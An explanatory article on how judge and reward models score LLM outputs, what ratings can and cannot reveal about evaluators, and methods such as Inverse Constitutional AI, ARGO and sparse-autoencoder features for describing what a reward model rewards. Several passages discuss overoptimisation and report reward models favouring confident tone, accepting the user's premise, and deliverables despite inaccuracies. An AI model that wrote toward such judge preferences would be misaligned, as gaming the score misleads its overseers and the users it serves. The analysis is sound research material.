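# Inferring what evaluators reward from judge models, and optimising text for it

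## What is a judge model, and what does it mean to recover an evaluator's preferences?

A judge model predicts, or stands in for, the rating an evaluator would give a piece of text. The evaluator can be a person, a group of people or another model. Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so developers of large language models use judge models to compare systems, pick the best of several outputs and supply the training signal for new models. Reinforcement learning researchers were fitting models to human choices several years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. Using an off-the-shelf language model as a judge became common after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported that strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other.

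If the scores track the evaluator, patterns in them should reveal something about what the evaluator rewards, and anyone who writes for that evaluator could use this information. Recovering an evaluator's preferences means inferring what it rewards from those patterns. When the evaluator is a model, "preference" means only that its output regularly favours texts with some property.

### From a customer's problem to a score

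Suppose a bank customer ordered a replacement card twelve days ago and writes to ask where it is. The courier's record shows that delivery failed because the address lacks a flat number. Reply A explains this, asks for the flat number and offers to send another card. Reply B apologises warmly, thanks the customer for waiting and gives the usual delivery time.

The customer needs a card, but a human rater chooses between the two replies by reading them, quite possibly without access to the courier's record. The choice will depend on which reply looks more useful, kinder or easier to read. A judge model reads the same text and predicts that choice.

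The text producer (the person or system that writes or shapes the text) then acts on the prediction. A producer can generate several drafts and send the one with the highest score, or train a model to write more replies like it. A producer can also revise the upstream text, which influences the evaluated output before it is written. This includes a system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives a model before any customer writes), a task instruction, or a source document such as the bank's delivery policy. For example, the producer could add an instruction to the system prompt to look up the courier's record first. Neither the customer nor the rater would see the instruction, but it could change every reply they read.

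The digital bank Nubank has run this chain with real customers, as Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) describe in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*. Three operations analysts labelled conversations yes or no on points such as whether the agent had checked the delivery data, and the team used the majority label as the reference. The team then wrote instructions for a judge model and used GEPA, an automatic prompt optimiser, to rewrite them so that the judge's verdicts came closer to the analysts' labels. On four such checks, the judges matched the analysts 73% to 89% of the time. The 89% comes from a test set of only about 27 conversations, on which a judge that always gave the more common label would have scored 78%.

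Staff traced the failures that the judges flagged to particular parts of the agent's instructions and rewrote those parts. They released the new versions to a share of customers and measured how likely customers were to recommend the service, using a survey score, and what proportion solved their problem without a human agent. The survey score rose by 37 percentage points compared with the older system, and the proportion rose by 29. Later versions also gained new tools, including the ability to reissue a card, so better wording cannot explain all of the improvement.

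### Reward models

A reward model is a judge model that developers train on pairwise comparisons to give each response a single number. A pairwise comparison records which of two responses to the same prompt a rater preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models. When asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the rater preferred that answer. The record includes the prompt, the two answers and the choice, but not the reason for it, which might have been the right name, the fuller sentence or the note of caution.

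Lambert (2026), in a textbook that is also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual construction. Developers take a language model, which normally outputs a probability for each possible next piece of text, and attach a small layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of a response into one number. The input is a prompt together with one response, and the output is that number, the reward r. Raters supply choices and no numbers, so training needs a rule that connects the two. The standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

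P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

In the card example, suppose the reward model gives reply A a score of 1.8 and reply B a score of 0.8. The gap is 1, and 1/(1 + exp(−1)) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that raters would choose A in about 73% of such comparisons. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%.

Training adjusts the model to make the raters' choices in the data as probable as possible. For each comparison, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. In this example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. Lowering the average penalty over the whole dataset raises the numbers the model gives to the kinds of response raters tend to choose.

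The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards. Adding 100 to every reward would leave every prediction unchanged, so a reward of 1.8 has no meaning on its own. Liu and colleagues point out that comparison data can identify only differences in reward.

### Language models as judges

A developer can also use a general language model as a judge without training it for the task. This prompted judge receives instructions, the text to assess and usually a rubric (written criteria for the score). The prompt for MT-Bench, the chat test in the 2023 paper, includes instructions to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to disregard the answers' length and order. The model must explain its comparison and finish with a code for A, B or a tie.

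Other designs ask for more or for less. The prompt in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) asks for written feedback on a single response and then an integer from 0 to 4. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) the judge may return one character, A or B, and the researchers get a finer measure from the probability that the model assigned to each letter. For the card example, with invented scores, the inputs and outputs would look like this:

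| Judge model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | The customer's message and reply A | 1.8 |
| Prompted judge, one reply | The message, reply A and a rubric | A few sentences of feedback, then a rating of 3 out of 4 |
| Prompted judge, two replies | The message, both replies and a rubric | "A", sometimes with an explanation |

*JudgeBench* (2024) compares reward models and prompted judges on the same test by having a reward model score each response separately and counting the higher-scoring response as its choice. The order of the responses can't affect a reward model used this way, but it can sway a prompted judge that sees both at once. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed three small models 1,120 pairs of responses twice, reversing the order the second time. The two verdicts differed in 25% of pairs for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite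 and 76% for Llama3-8B-Instruct.

A judge model's labels also depend on how the rubric is worded. Gupta and colleagues measured how much different models agreed when given the same judge instructions, using Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. With the first, hand-written instructions for one of the checks, kappa between GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini was 0, because GPT-4.1-mini gave every conversation the same label. With the optimised instructions, it was 0.745. A description of what GPT-4.1-mini rewards therefore means little unless it specifies the rubric.

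### Judge, raters and quality

"What the evaluator wants" could mean any of three things. The judge model's preferences are whatever raises the score it gives. The raters' preferences are whatever makes the people in the rating pool choose one reply over another. The quality is what the raters were asked to assess, which in the card example is whether the reply helps the customer get a card.

A judge model and human raters can give similar scores on average but disagree about individual answers. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tested a chatbot that answers students' questions about policy, with human raters and GPT-5.4 both scoring its answers from 0 to 2. On groundedness (whether the retrieved documents support the answer), the averages were nearly identical, 1.63 from the humans and 1.67 from the judge, but kappa was only 0.40, so the two often disagreed about individual answers. On correctness,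 the judge's average was higher than the humans', 1.44 against 1.24, and kappa was only 0.14. A producer who tuned the chatbot to the judge's correctness score would be using a laxer standard than the raters'.

The gap between a judge's scores and people's varies with the task. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found that a judge's scores correlated at 0.58 with the average of three human raters for image generation, but at only 0.17 for outreach and 0.16 for building acronyms. Some of the gap comes from disagreement among the raters, since no judge can be expected to agree with people more than they agree with each other.

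How much people agree depends on what they are judging and how agreement is calculated. Feng and colleagues cite agreement between annotators of 66% on a dataset called AlpacaFarm and 63% on MT-Bench. The MT-Bench figure is well below the 80% from the 2023 paper, and the most likely explanation is that the two figures treat ties differently. Trained annotators with a clear rubric can agree closely. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), three annotators scored 200 complaint-handling dialogues for the fairness of the treatment, the procedure and the outcome, and their rankings correlated at 0.77 to 0.83.

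Agreement among raters doesn't show that a reply is good. The customers in those 200 dialogues were simulated, so no real customer could confirm that a problem was fixed. In the card example, a third reply could invent a failed delivery in the same helpful tone as reply A. A rater without the courier's record couldn't tell the invented reply from reply A, and a judge model that predicted raters perfectly would score the two alike. Feng and colleagues add that annotators miss small errors in long answers and favour answers that fit their own false beliefs.

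*Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge model's scores with whether clients later made a purchase. The judge used a seven-dimension rubric to score 60 sales conversations between human consultants and parents on a Chinese matchmaking platform. How well the consultant drew out the client's needs correlated with a purchase at 0.37, and the pacing of the conversation at 0.35. Remembering what the client had said earlier correlated at only 0.02, and the combined score at 0.27, less than either of the first two dimensions alone. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the rubric rather than the judge, since a human who followed the same criteria would have the same problem. The sample is small and comes from one platform, and a purchase was what the company wanted, which may or may not have been good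 for the parents. But the study does show that a judge can follow its rubric faithfully and still score qualities that don't predict the outcome.

A proxy is a measurable score that someone uses in place of the quality they care about. A judge's score is a proxy for the raters' choices, which are themselves a proxy for quality. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law, which Lambert also quotes, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, Gupta and colleagues note that a team can raise Nubank's survey score by sending hard cases and frustrated customers to human staff, which leaves the agent with easy questions and makes it no better at answering them. The corresponding failure with judge models is overoptimisation, in which the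 judge's score keeps rising after quality has stalled or begun to fall.

### Explicit and implicit recovery

Explicit recovery produces a written description of what the evaluator rewards. An analyst looks at which replies won and writes down what they have in common, for example that they name the cause of a delay. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) formalises this task. It starts from a set of pairwise comparisons and searches for a constitution, here a short list of plain-language principles, that lets a language model reconstruct the original choices as well as possible. It measures success by agreement, the percentage of pairs on which the model, following the list, makes the same choice as the raters. People can read such a list, argue with it or give it to a writer, but a list can reproduce the choices without stating the raters' actual reasons.

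Implicit recovery finds text that the judge model scores highly without identifying why. An optimiser proposes texts, the judge scores them, and the optimiser keeps or builds on the best ones. The simplest version is to draft several replies, say sixteen, and keep the top scorer. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts a language model's parameters so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The team may notice months later that the replies have grown longer, or that they all open with an apology, and only then suspect that length or apologies were raising the scores.

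The two can overlap. Nubank's optimiser rewrote the judge instructions by trial and error, but it produced a rubric that staff could read. The feedback came from the analysts' labels and written reasons, so the rubric approximated the analysts' preferences. If the team had run the same optimiser on the customer-service agent's instructions, with the judge's score as the feedback, it would have been recovering the judge's preferences, including where the judge and the analysts disagreed.

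## How much do ratings reveal about what an evaluator wants?

A set of ratings usually fits several accounts of what the evaluator rewards. Collecting more ratings rules out some of them, but others would fit even an unlimited number. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would settle its value. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how far reward functions, the rules that assign rewards, are identifiable. For each kind of data, they list the changes one could make to the reward function without changing the data. The remaining ambiguity matters to a text producer only if accounts that fit the ratings equally well recommend different texts.

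### Scores for different prompts

Adding the same number to every reward changes no Bradley–Terry prediction. The number can even be different for each prompt x, because a constant c(x) cancels within the pair:

(r(x, A) + c(x)) − (r(x, B) + c(x)) = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

Suppose the same reward model scores two replies to a mortgage question 5.2 and 4.2. The gap is 1, as it was between the card replies' scores of 1.8 and 0.8, so the model again predicts a 73% chance that a rater prefers the higher-scored reply. Subtracting 4 from both mortgage scores wouldn't change that prediction, so the 5.2 is no evidence that raters like that reply better than the card reply scored 1.8. A team that ranks its topics by average reward is therefore relying on differences that the comparisons don't determine.

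Determining a response's average reward and how much that reward varies takes another kind of label. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds two yes-or-no labels to individual responses, recording whether the response clears a lower and a higher quality threshold. The paper includes a proof that these labels determine both quantities if rewards follow a normal distribution.

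Even for a single prompt, the gap between two rewards measures how often raters choose one reply over the other, not how much the choice matters. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare two improvements that nearly every rater would choose: correcting an obvious spelling mistake, and replacing dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. Bradley–Terry gives both the same reward gap. In their main illustration, one model fixes a medical error worth 100 units on one prompt, while a rival is better by 0.2 units on each of two others and so wins two comparisons out of three. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only which response won can always find the model its developer would most prefer.

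They then asked five labellers how much they would pay to swap the worse response for the better one, across more than 25,000 pairs. The labellers reported that this took 6–10% longer than choosing between the responses. On held-out pairs, a model trained on the amounts predicted them with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on choices. The first model would be expected to do better because it was trained on the amounts, and the labellers didn't pay real money. Still, the size of the difference suggests that choices leave out much of what the labellers thought important.

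Estimating how much better one response is than another also depends on an assumption about raters' mistakes. Skalse and colleagues show that raters who always chose the better response would reveal only the order of the responses. Raters who err more often when two responses are close in quality also reveal how far apart they are, because a 55–45 split implies a smaller gap than a 95–5 split. This works only if the errors follow the assumed formula and many raters judge each pair. Whitfill and Slocum note that real datasets typically contain one comparison per pair.

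### Length or accuracy?

Suppose a reward model scores replies on two features, length and accuracy, and multiplies each by a weight. In every pair in the data, the preferred reply is one unit longer and one unit more accurate. With weights of (1, 1), the preferred reply scores 1 + 1 = 2 points higher. It also scores 2 points higher with weights of (2, 0), which reward only length, or (0, 2), which reward only accuracy. All three sets of weights predict that the preferred reply wins 88% of the time, so the data can't distinguish between them. Weights of (5, −3) fit just as well, even though they penalise accuracy.

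We now add one pair in which the first reply is one unit more accurate and the second is one unit longer. The rater picks the more accurate reply. The last column uses the training penalty from the card example, where lower is better.

| Weights (length, accuracy) | Predicted wins in the original pairs | Chance of picking the accurate reply in the new pair | Penalty on the new pair |
|---|---|---|---|
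| (1, 1) | 88% | 50% | 0.69 |
| (2, 0) | 88% | 12% | 2.13 |
| (0, 2) | 88% | 88% | 0.13 |

The new pair counts heavily against the length-only account, under which the rater's choice had a 12% chance. It does much less to distinguish the other two accounts, since an evaluator who values both features equally would pick the accurate reply half the time. Choosing between those two would take several more pairs of this kind.

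Without such pairs, something other than the ratings determines which weights the model learns. Developers often add a penalty on the sum of the squared weights to stop them from growing without limit. Among weights that add up to 2, the penalty is smallest at (1, 1), where the sum of squares is 2, compared with 4 at (2, 0). The equal weights would then result from the penalty and would not be evidence that raters value length and accuracy equally.

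Real reward models have far more than two features. Liu and colleagues report that the internal representation of a response has 4,096 numbers in LLaMA 7B and 8,192 in LLaMA 70B. They show that fitting a linear reward to comparisons is a logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features, so the data can't show how much the evaluator values a combination of features that never differs within a pair.

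The tie is harmless while new replies resemble the old pairs, but it matters once a producer optimises replies for the score. Padding a reply by one unit raises its score by 2 under weights of (2, 0) and does not change it under (0, 2).

### What the comparisons cover

The example assumed that raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the data instead. They treat a dataset as a collection of prompts, each with a winning and a losing response. They define what the dataset encodes as the probability that one response beats another, given the prompt and that the two were compared. This definition does not assume a hidden quality score.

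Pukdee and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry can represent preference probabilities exactly if, for each prompt, the winning and losing responses are drawn independently from two separate pools. The reward of a response is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among winners to its frequency among losers. Conversely, if Bradley–Terry fits a set of preferences, some dataset drawn from two independent pools would encode the same preferences. They warn that the model may fit badly when someone produces the winning response by editing the losing one. This complicates work for an analyst who wants to separate the effects of length and accuracy, because the obvious way to do so is to edit one feature of a reply.

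The formula also fails when preferences are circular. Raters might choose A over B for its accuracy, B over C for its tone and C over A for its brevity. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes this as a standard violation of Bradley–Terry that arises when different attributes decide different comparisons. If each preferred option wins two-thirds of the time and all three pairs are equally common, the best-fitting rewards for A, B and C are identical. The model then predicts a 50% win rate for every pair, and an analyst would conclude that raters had no preference.

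Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and the best possible fit, training finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true probabilities. They measure closeness by KL divergence (a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another) and weight each pair by how often it appears in the data, so the choice of pairs affects the rewards. In a simulation with 16 items, they raised the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the preferences followed Bradley–Terry, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 when they didn't. The theory implies that part of the error in the second case would remain even with unlimited data.

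Recovery is also limited to pairs that the data contain. *ResponseRank* (2025) likewise argues that a reward model's comparison of two responses is meaningful only if similar training comparisons connect them. To test the effect of coverage, Pukdee and colleagues trained four reward models, each on 10,000 pairs from a different public dataset, and tested them all on general instructions from one of those datasets, UltraFeedback. The correct answers came from another reward model, so the scores measure agreement with that model, not with people. The model trained on UltraFeedback was right 82% of the time, and the one trained on SHP, another general collection, 78%. The two trained on datasets that emphasise safety scored 74% and 75%, although the learned gaps between responses were larger in those datasets than in SHP.

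Skalse and colleagues study tasks with many steps, in which a rater compares complete sequences. Under their assumptions, reward can move from one step to another without changing any comparison, as long as the differences between the sequences' total rewards stay the same. By the same reasoning, ratings of a whole customer-service chat also can't show which turn earned the approval.

### Raters who want different things

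Suppose 60% of raters always choose a brief reply and 40% always choose a detailed one. If the dataset doesn't record who made each choice, it shows only that the brief reply won 60% of the time. A reward model fits this by scoring the brief reply ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher than the detailed one. That gap describes a rater who picks the brief reply six times in ten, but no rater in the pool does this. It understates how firmly the majority prefer brevity and gets the minority's preference backwards. A producer who always sends the highest-scoring draft will send the brief one to everybody, including the 40% who prefer detail.

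The same 60% could come from a very different pool. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices can't distinguish stable disagreement from random variation or from raters who have no preference but must pick something. They also show which extra questions would. The table applies their formulas to the 60–40 split:

| What the raters are like | Two different raters disagree | One rater, asked twice, gives different answers | Picks "no preference" when offered it |
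|---|---|---|---|
| All pick the brief reply 60% of the time | 48% | 48% | 0% |
| 60% always want brevity, 40% always want detail | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% always want brevity, 80% don't mind and guess | 48% | 40% | 80% |

The first column shows what ordinary data provide, and it is the same in every row. Asking some raters twice and letting them decline to choose would distinguish the three pools. The right response is to average over more ratings for the first pool, offer two versions for the second, and ask a better question for the third. The method assumes that raters don't remember their first answer when they give the second, but real raters may remember it, and Saravanan and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data.

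Careless reading creates a similar problem. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) covers raters who sometimes make a default choice because they aren't paying attention. Any reward function could explain the observed choices, given some set of defaults, so neither more ratings of the same kind nor a larger reward model can show which reward function is correct.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) groups these cases under the name hidden context, meaning anything that affects the ratings but isn't part of the reward model's input. Its example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of the users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose, with invented values, that the information is worth 10 units to each of the 20% who need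 it and −1 unit to everyone else, whom it annoys. Including it brings an average benefit of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units, but 80% of comparisons favour leaving it out, so the reward model learns to give higher scores to responses without it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by its average win rate against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly and a model flexible enough to represent any reward function. Under this rule, adding a third reply can change the order of the first two. For example, if a rambling reply is added to the brief and detailed ones, the 60% might rank them brief, detailed, rambling, and the 40% might rank them detailed, rambling, brief. The brief reply beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 60%. The detailed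 reply beats the brief one 40% of the time and the rambling one every time, so its average is 70%, and it gets the highest reward. Solving the Bradley–Terry equations gives a prediction that 58% of raters prefer detail to brevity, when only 40% do. Adding a reply that nobody ranked first would therefore lead the analyst to report the opposite of the majority's view.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count also rewards dishonesty. In this example, the 60% could return the brief reply to first place by claiming to prefer the rambling reply to the detailed one.

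If hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response, the learned order still matches the order of average benefit. The two orders can differ when some responses divide people more than others, as the Pell Grant information does. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Fuller answers can help with the related problem of identifying what groups the raters fall into. If half the raters rank three replies one way and half rank them in the reverse order, every pair splits 50–50. The same happens if the raters are spread evenly over all six possible orders. Asking each rater to rank all three replies would distinguish the two pools.

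An analyst can sometimes detect that ratings depend on hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a model that outputs a range of possible rewards for each response instead of one number. They calculated r², the share of the variation in reward that the text explains, using a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version of the model, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness ratings and 0.77 on the harmlessness ratings, but 0.53 on the two combined. A low r² is a sign that one reward function is covering several standards, though it doesn't identify them.

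### From the judge back to the raters

An analyst who studies a judge model's scores faces all of these limits and another, because the scores also reflect preferences that no rater expressed. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom".

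Christian and colleagues then examined ten leading reward models on 54 questions of this type. Those built on Llama ranked words about achievement higher, while those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. The difference was medium-sized, and the underlying language models had the same leanings before any preference training. When the team trained new reward models on identical data, the difference appeared again and was hard to remove. One-word answers are unusual, so raters probably compare few of them, and the starting model's leanings may affect their scores more than the scores of ordinary replies.

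The judge also smooths out the raters' noise. A reward model gives the same reply the same score every time, so if raters split 60–40 in favour of the brief reply, a judge trained on their choices always ranks that reply first. This makes the judge's verdicts easier to reproduce with a written list of principles than the raters' own choices, so the list can look like a more accurate description of the raters than it is. Suppose a list reproduces 90% of a judge's verdicts, and the judge agrees with the raters on 75% of pairs. The list could agree with the raters on anything from 65% to 85% of pairs, depending on how many of its departures from the judge fall on pairs where the judge disagrees with the raters. Even a list that reproduced every verdict would disagree with the raters on a quarter of pairs.

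Some of that quarter may come from disagreement among raters rather than the judge's errors. In the 60–40 pool, even a judge that predicted the split exactly could match at most 60% of individual choices. An analyst needs repeated ratings to separate the two sources. If the raters are themselves models, the original labels already carry a model's biases. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) notes that developers may use human annotators, reward models or language-model judges to pick the preferred response.

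The Gemma and Llama results suggest a partial check, which is to train two reward models on the same ratings from different starting models and look for pairs on which they disagree. The ratings can't explain a disagreement, since both models learned from them. Agreement is weaker evidence that a preference comes from the ratings, because the two starting models can share a bias.

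## Can an evaluator's preferences be written out in words?

An analyst can write down one account of what an evaluator rewards and check how well it predicts new choices, even when the ratings fit several accounts. Researchers have derived such descriptions from evaluators' choices, from a reward model's scores and from features inside language models. The descriptions are readable and predict choices better than chance, but it is harder to establish whether they state the evaluator's reasons.

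### Principles from comparisons

Constitutional AI is a training method in which developers write a list of principles and a language model judges responses by them. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (ICAI) reverses this and searches for the constitution c that gives the highest value of

agreement(p_o, p_M(c)), where c has at most n principles

Here p_o is the original set of choices and p_M(c) is the set of choices that a language model M makes when its prompt contains the constitution. If the raters chose A, A, B and A in four comparisons and the model chooses A, B, B and A, three of the four choices match, so agreement is 75%.

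Nobody can try every possible list of sentences, so the algorithm generates candidates and discards most of them:

1. A language model reads one comparison at a time, including the rater's choice, and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. An embedding model converts each principle into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a clustering program groups the principles with similar meanings.
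3. The program removes duplicates by keeping one principle, picked at random, from each cluster.
4. A language model tests each remaining principle on the comparisons. It records which response the principle favours, or that the principle isn't relevant.
5. The program filters out principles that make the reconstruction worse or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top n.

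In the card example, the first step might produce "select the reply that names the cause of the delay" and "select the reply that asks for missing information". Both explain why a rater picked reply A, and only other comparisons can show which one applies more widely. This may be why testing and filtering matter so much. When the researchers removed both steps, agreement fell on every dataset, and no other change to the algorithm reduced it as much.

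If a language model already tends to pick the responses that raters prefer, high agreement with them doesn't show that a constitution has captured their preferences. This was the case on AlpacaEval, a collection of instructions with pairs of responses that people have compared. GPT-4o matched most of the human choices without a constitution, and adding one brought no improvement.

To deal with this, the researchers reversed every label, so the data recorded the opposite of people's choices. Without a constitution, GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed choices. With a constitution derived from 65 pairs, it matched 66% of the choices in 65 new pairs. In a repeat with 324 pairs for deriving the constitution and 324 for testing, it matched 34% without the constitution and 61% with it. The constitution must have carried information about the data, since GPT-4o usually disagreed with the reversed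 labels without one. However, GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitutions, so the result also depended on which model used them.

The team then tested a set of suspicious principles on about 13,000 comparisons. A principle that favours numbered lists applied to only 12% of AlpacaEval pairs, but raters chose the response with the list in 73% of those. A principle that favours overly general and vague responses matched raters' choices only 27% of the time on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots, and 26% on PRISM, so people usually chose the more specific response.

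The method can also describe an individual's preferences. The researchers wrote separate constitutions for two Chatbot Arena users who had rated 9 and 12 pairs. Each constitution improved agreement with its own user's choices but transferred poorly to the other user's. The researchers had too few ratings to set any aside for testing, so some of the improvement may come from principles that fit by chance.

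### Rubrics that imitate a reward model

Analysts can also describe a reward model directly, using its scores in place of the raters' choices. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, present a method from OpenAI called ARGO, short for Automated Rubric Grader Optimization. It trains one language model, the policy, to write rubrics. A second language model, whose parameters stay fixed, judges pairs of responses by each rubric. The aim is to find the rubric that minimises the average, over the comparisons, of

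KL( rm(y1 > y2 | x), llm(y1 > y2 | x, rubric) )

The prompt is x and the two responses are y1 and y2. The first term is the reward model's probability that y1 is better, and the second is the rubric-guided judge's probability. In the card example, the reward model gave reply A a 73% chance of winning. The KL divergence for four possible judges would be:

| Judge's probability that reply A is better | Verdict | KL divergence |
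|---|---|---|
| 73% | A | 0 |
| 95% | A | 0.26 |
| 50% | Tie | 0.11 |
| 27% | B | 0.46 |

ICAI's agreement measure would give the first two judges the same score because both choose A. ARGO's objective penalises the second judge for overconfidence, more heavily than it penalises a judge with no preference.

Training repeats four steps. The policy writes a batch of candidate rubrics, each with criteria and a scoring scheme. The judge applies every rubric to the training comparisons, and the program measures how closely the resulting preferences match the reward model's. A reinforcement learning update then makes the policy more likely to write rubrics like those that matched well. Finally, the program rewrites the policy's prompt to include feedback on which earlier rubrics worked.

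Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two reward models, one based on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on those of experts who knew OpenAI's policies well. For the first model, a top-scoring rubric put relevance and usable content ahead of accuracy, and described concrete deliverables as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also rewarded a confident tone and answers that accept the user's premise. For the second, a top-scoring rubric emphasised exact instructions and factual accuracy, and penalised false claims of having done something, such as "email sent".

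Sodhi and colleagues attribute the contrast partly to ordinary users caring less about accuracy than experts do, and partly to the two groups having seen different prompts and responses. If the responses shown to ordinary users rarely contained errors that a reader could spot, those users' choices would have given a reward model little training signal for accuracy.

On held-out data from the ordinary users, rubrics trained on the reward model's labels predicted that model's labels, not the users' own choices, with about 76% accuracy. Rubrics trained on the users' raw choices reached about 64%. Sodhi and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because the reward model smooths out noise in the users' choices, but they don't specify which labels they used to score the 64%. If they used the raw choices, some of the gap comes from noise that no rubric could predict. If they used the reward model's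 labels, the first set of rubrics had the advantage of being trained on the same kind of labels they were scored against.

ARGO also produced a rubric for a reward model that scores web page design. The rubric gave the most weight to content quality, layout and typography, and less to usability and whether the page worked. In one example, the reward model scored a page with a stronger layout higher even though its buttons were broken. The reward model was trained on comparisons of how pages looked, so the rubric may reflect how raters judged appearance more than what they would want from a working page. This is useful to know before using the score to train a model that builds websites.

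Early in training, the rubrics for the experts had elaborate rules, such as a cap on the total score for any response that invented a citation. Rubrics from the middle of training gave explicit weights, for example 30% for fulfilling the task and 20% for accuracy. The latest rubrics gave the most accurate predictions, although they dropped most of the caps and weights and left the judge to combine the criteria.

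Sodhi and colleagues also note that ARGO learns one rubric for a whole domain, which may be too coarse for a domain that includes both sales reports and legal documents. They don't know whether deleting an unwanted criterion from a rubric and training a model against the edited version would remove the corresponding behaviour.

### Features inside models

In both ICAI and ARGO, a language model must propose a criterion before it can be tested. Other methods first look for patterns in a language model's internal numbers and name them afterwards. Many use a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that turns a list of these numbers into a combination of features and then tries to rebuild the list from those features. Training allows only a few features to be active at once, which tends to make each one correspond to something a person can recognise.

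In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) applied this technique to seven preference datasets. They used an embedding model to convert each response in a pair into a list of numbers, then subtracted one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder learned 32 features of these differences, of which about four are active in a typical pair. GPT-5 read five pairs in which a feature was strongly active and described what distinguished the responses. A smaller model applied the description to 300 other pairs, and the team kept the feature only if the model's judgements correlated significantly with the feature's values.

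The last step relates each feature to the raters' choices through a logistic regression:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

The function σ converts any number into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry formula. Here z is the strength of the feature, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α is a constant. A positive β means that raters tend to choose the response with more of the feature, after allowing for length.

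Only this last step needs the ratings, so analysts can use the earlier steps to see what a dataset could reveal before paying anyone to rate it. In PRISM, 21 language models wrote the responses, which mostly differ in tone, style and willingness to answer. In the Community Alignment dataset, a single model wrote four responses with deliberately diverse values, and these differ more in content. Raters had similar instructions for both datasets, but the two can't measure the same preferences.

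The preferences Movva and colleagues found also varied between datasets. On LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), headings, lists and bold text raised a response's predicted win rate by 19 percentage points, while refusing the request lowered it by 31. Jokes helped on Reddit and LMArena but hurt in HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpful and harmless answers, so an analyst who pooled the datasets could easily conclude that raters don't care about jokes.

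Individual raters differed too. In Community Alignment, raters generally preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. This estimate was possible because the dataset records who made each choice.

Movva and colleagues measured how well the features predicted choices using AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. The features averaged 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same choices, so they achieved about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. They excluded questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding, because embeddings are unlikely to represent whether an answer is right. A bank that wants to know how much its raters value accurate delivery information would therefore need a different method.

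The team also tested the features without relying on prediction, by comparing them with the explanations some Community Alignment raters had written for their choices. The method had never used these explanations. In 5,000 pairs, a language model matched 60.4% of the explanations to at least one active feature, compared with 33.3% for the same number of randomly chosen inactive features. The high rate for random features suggests that the matching was generous, and people are often poor at explaining their own choices. Still, the difference is hard to explain if the features were unrelated to the raters' reasons.

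#### From features to the reward

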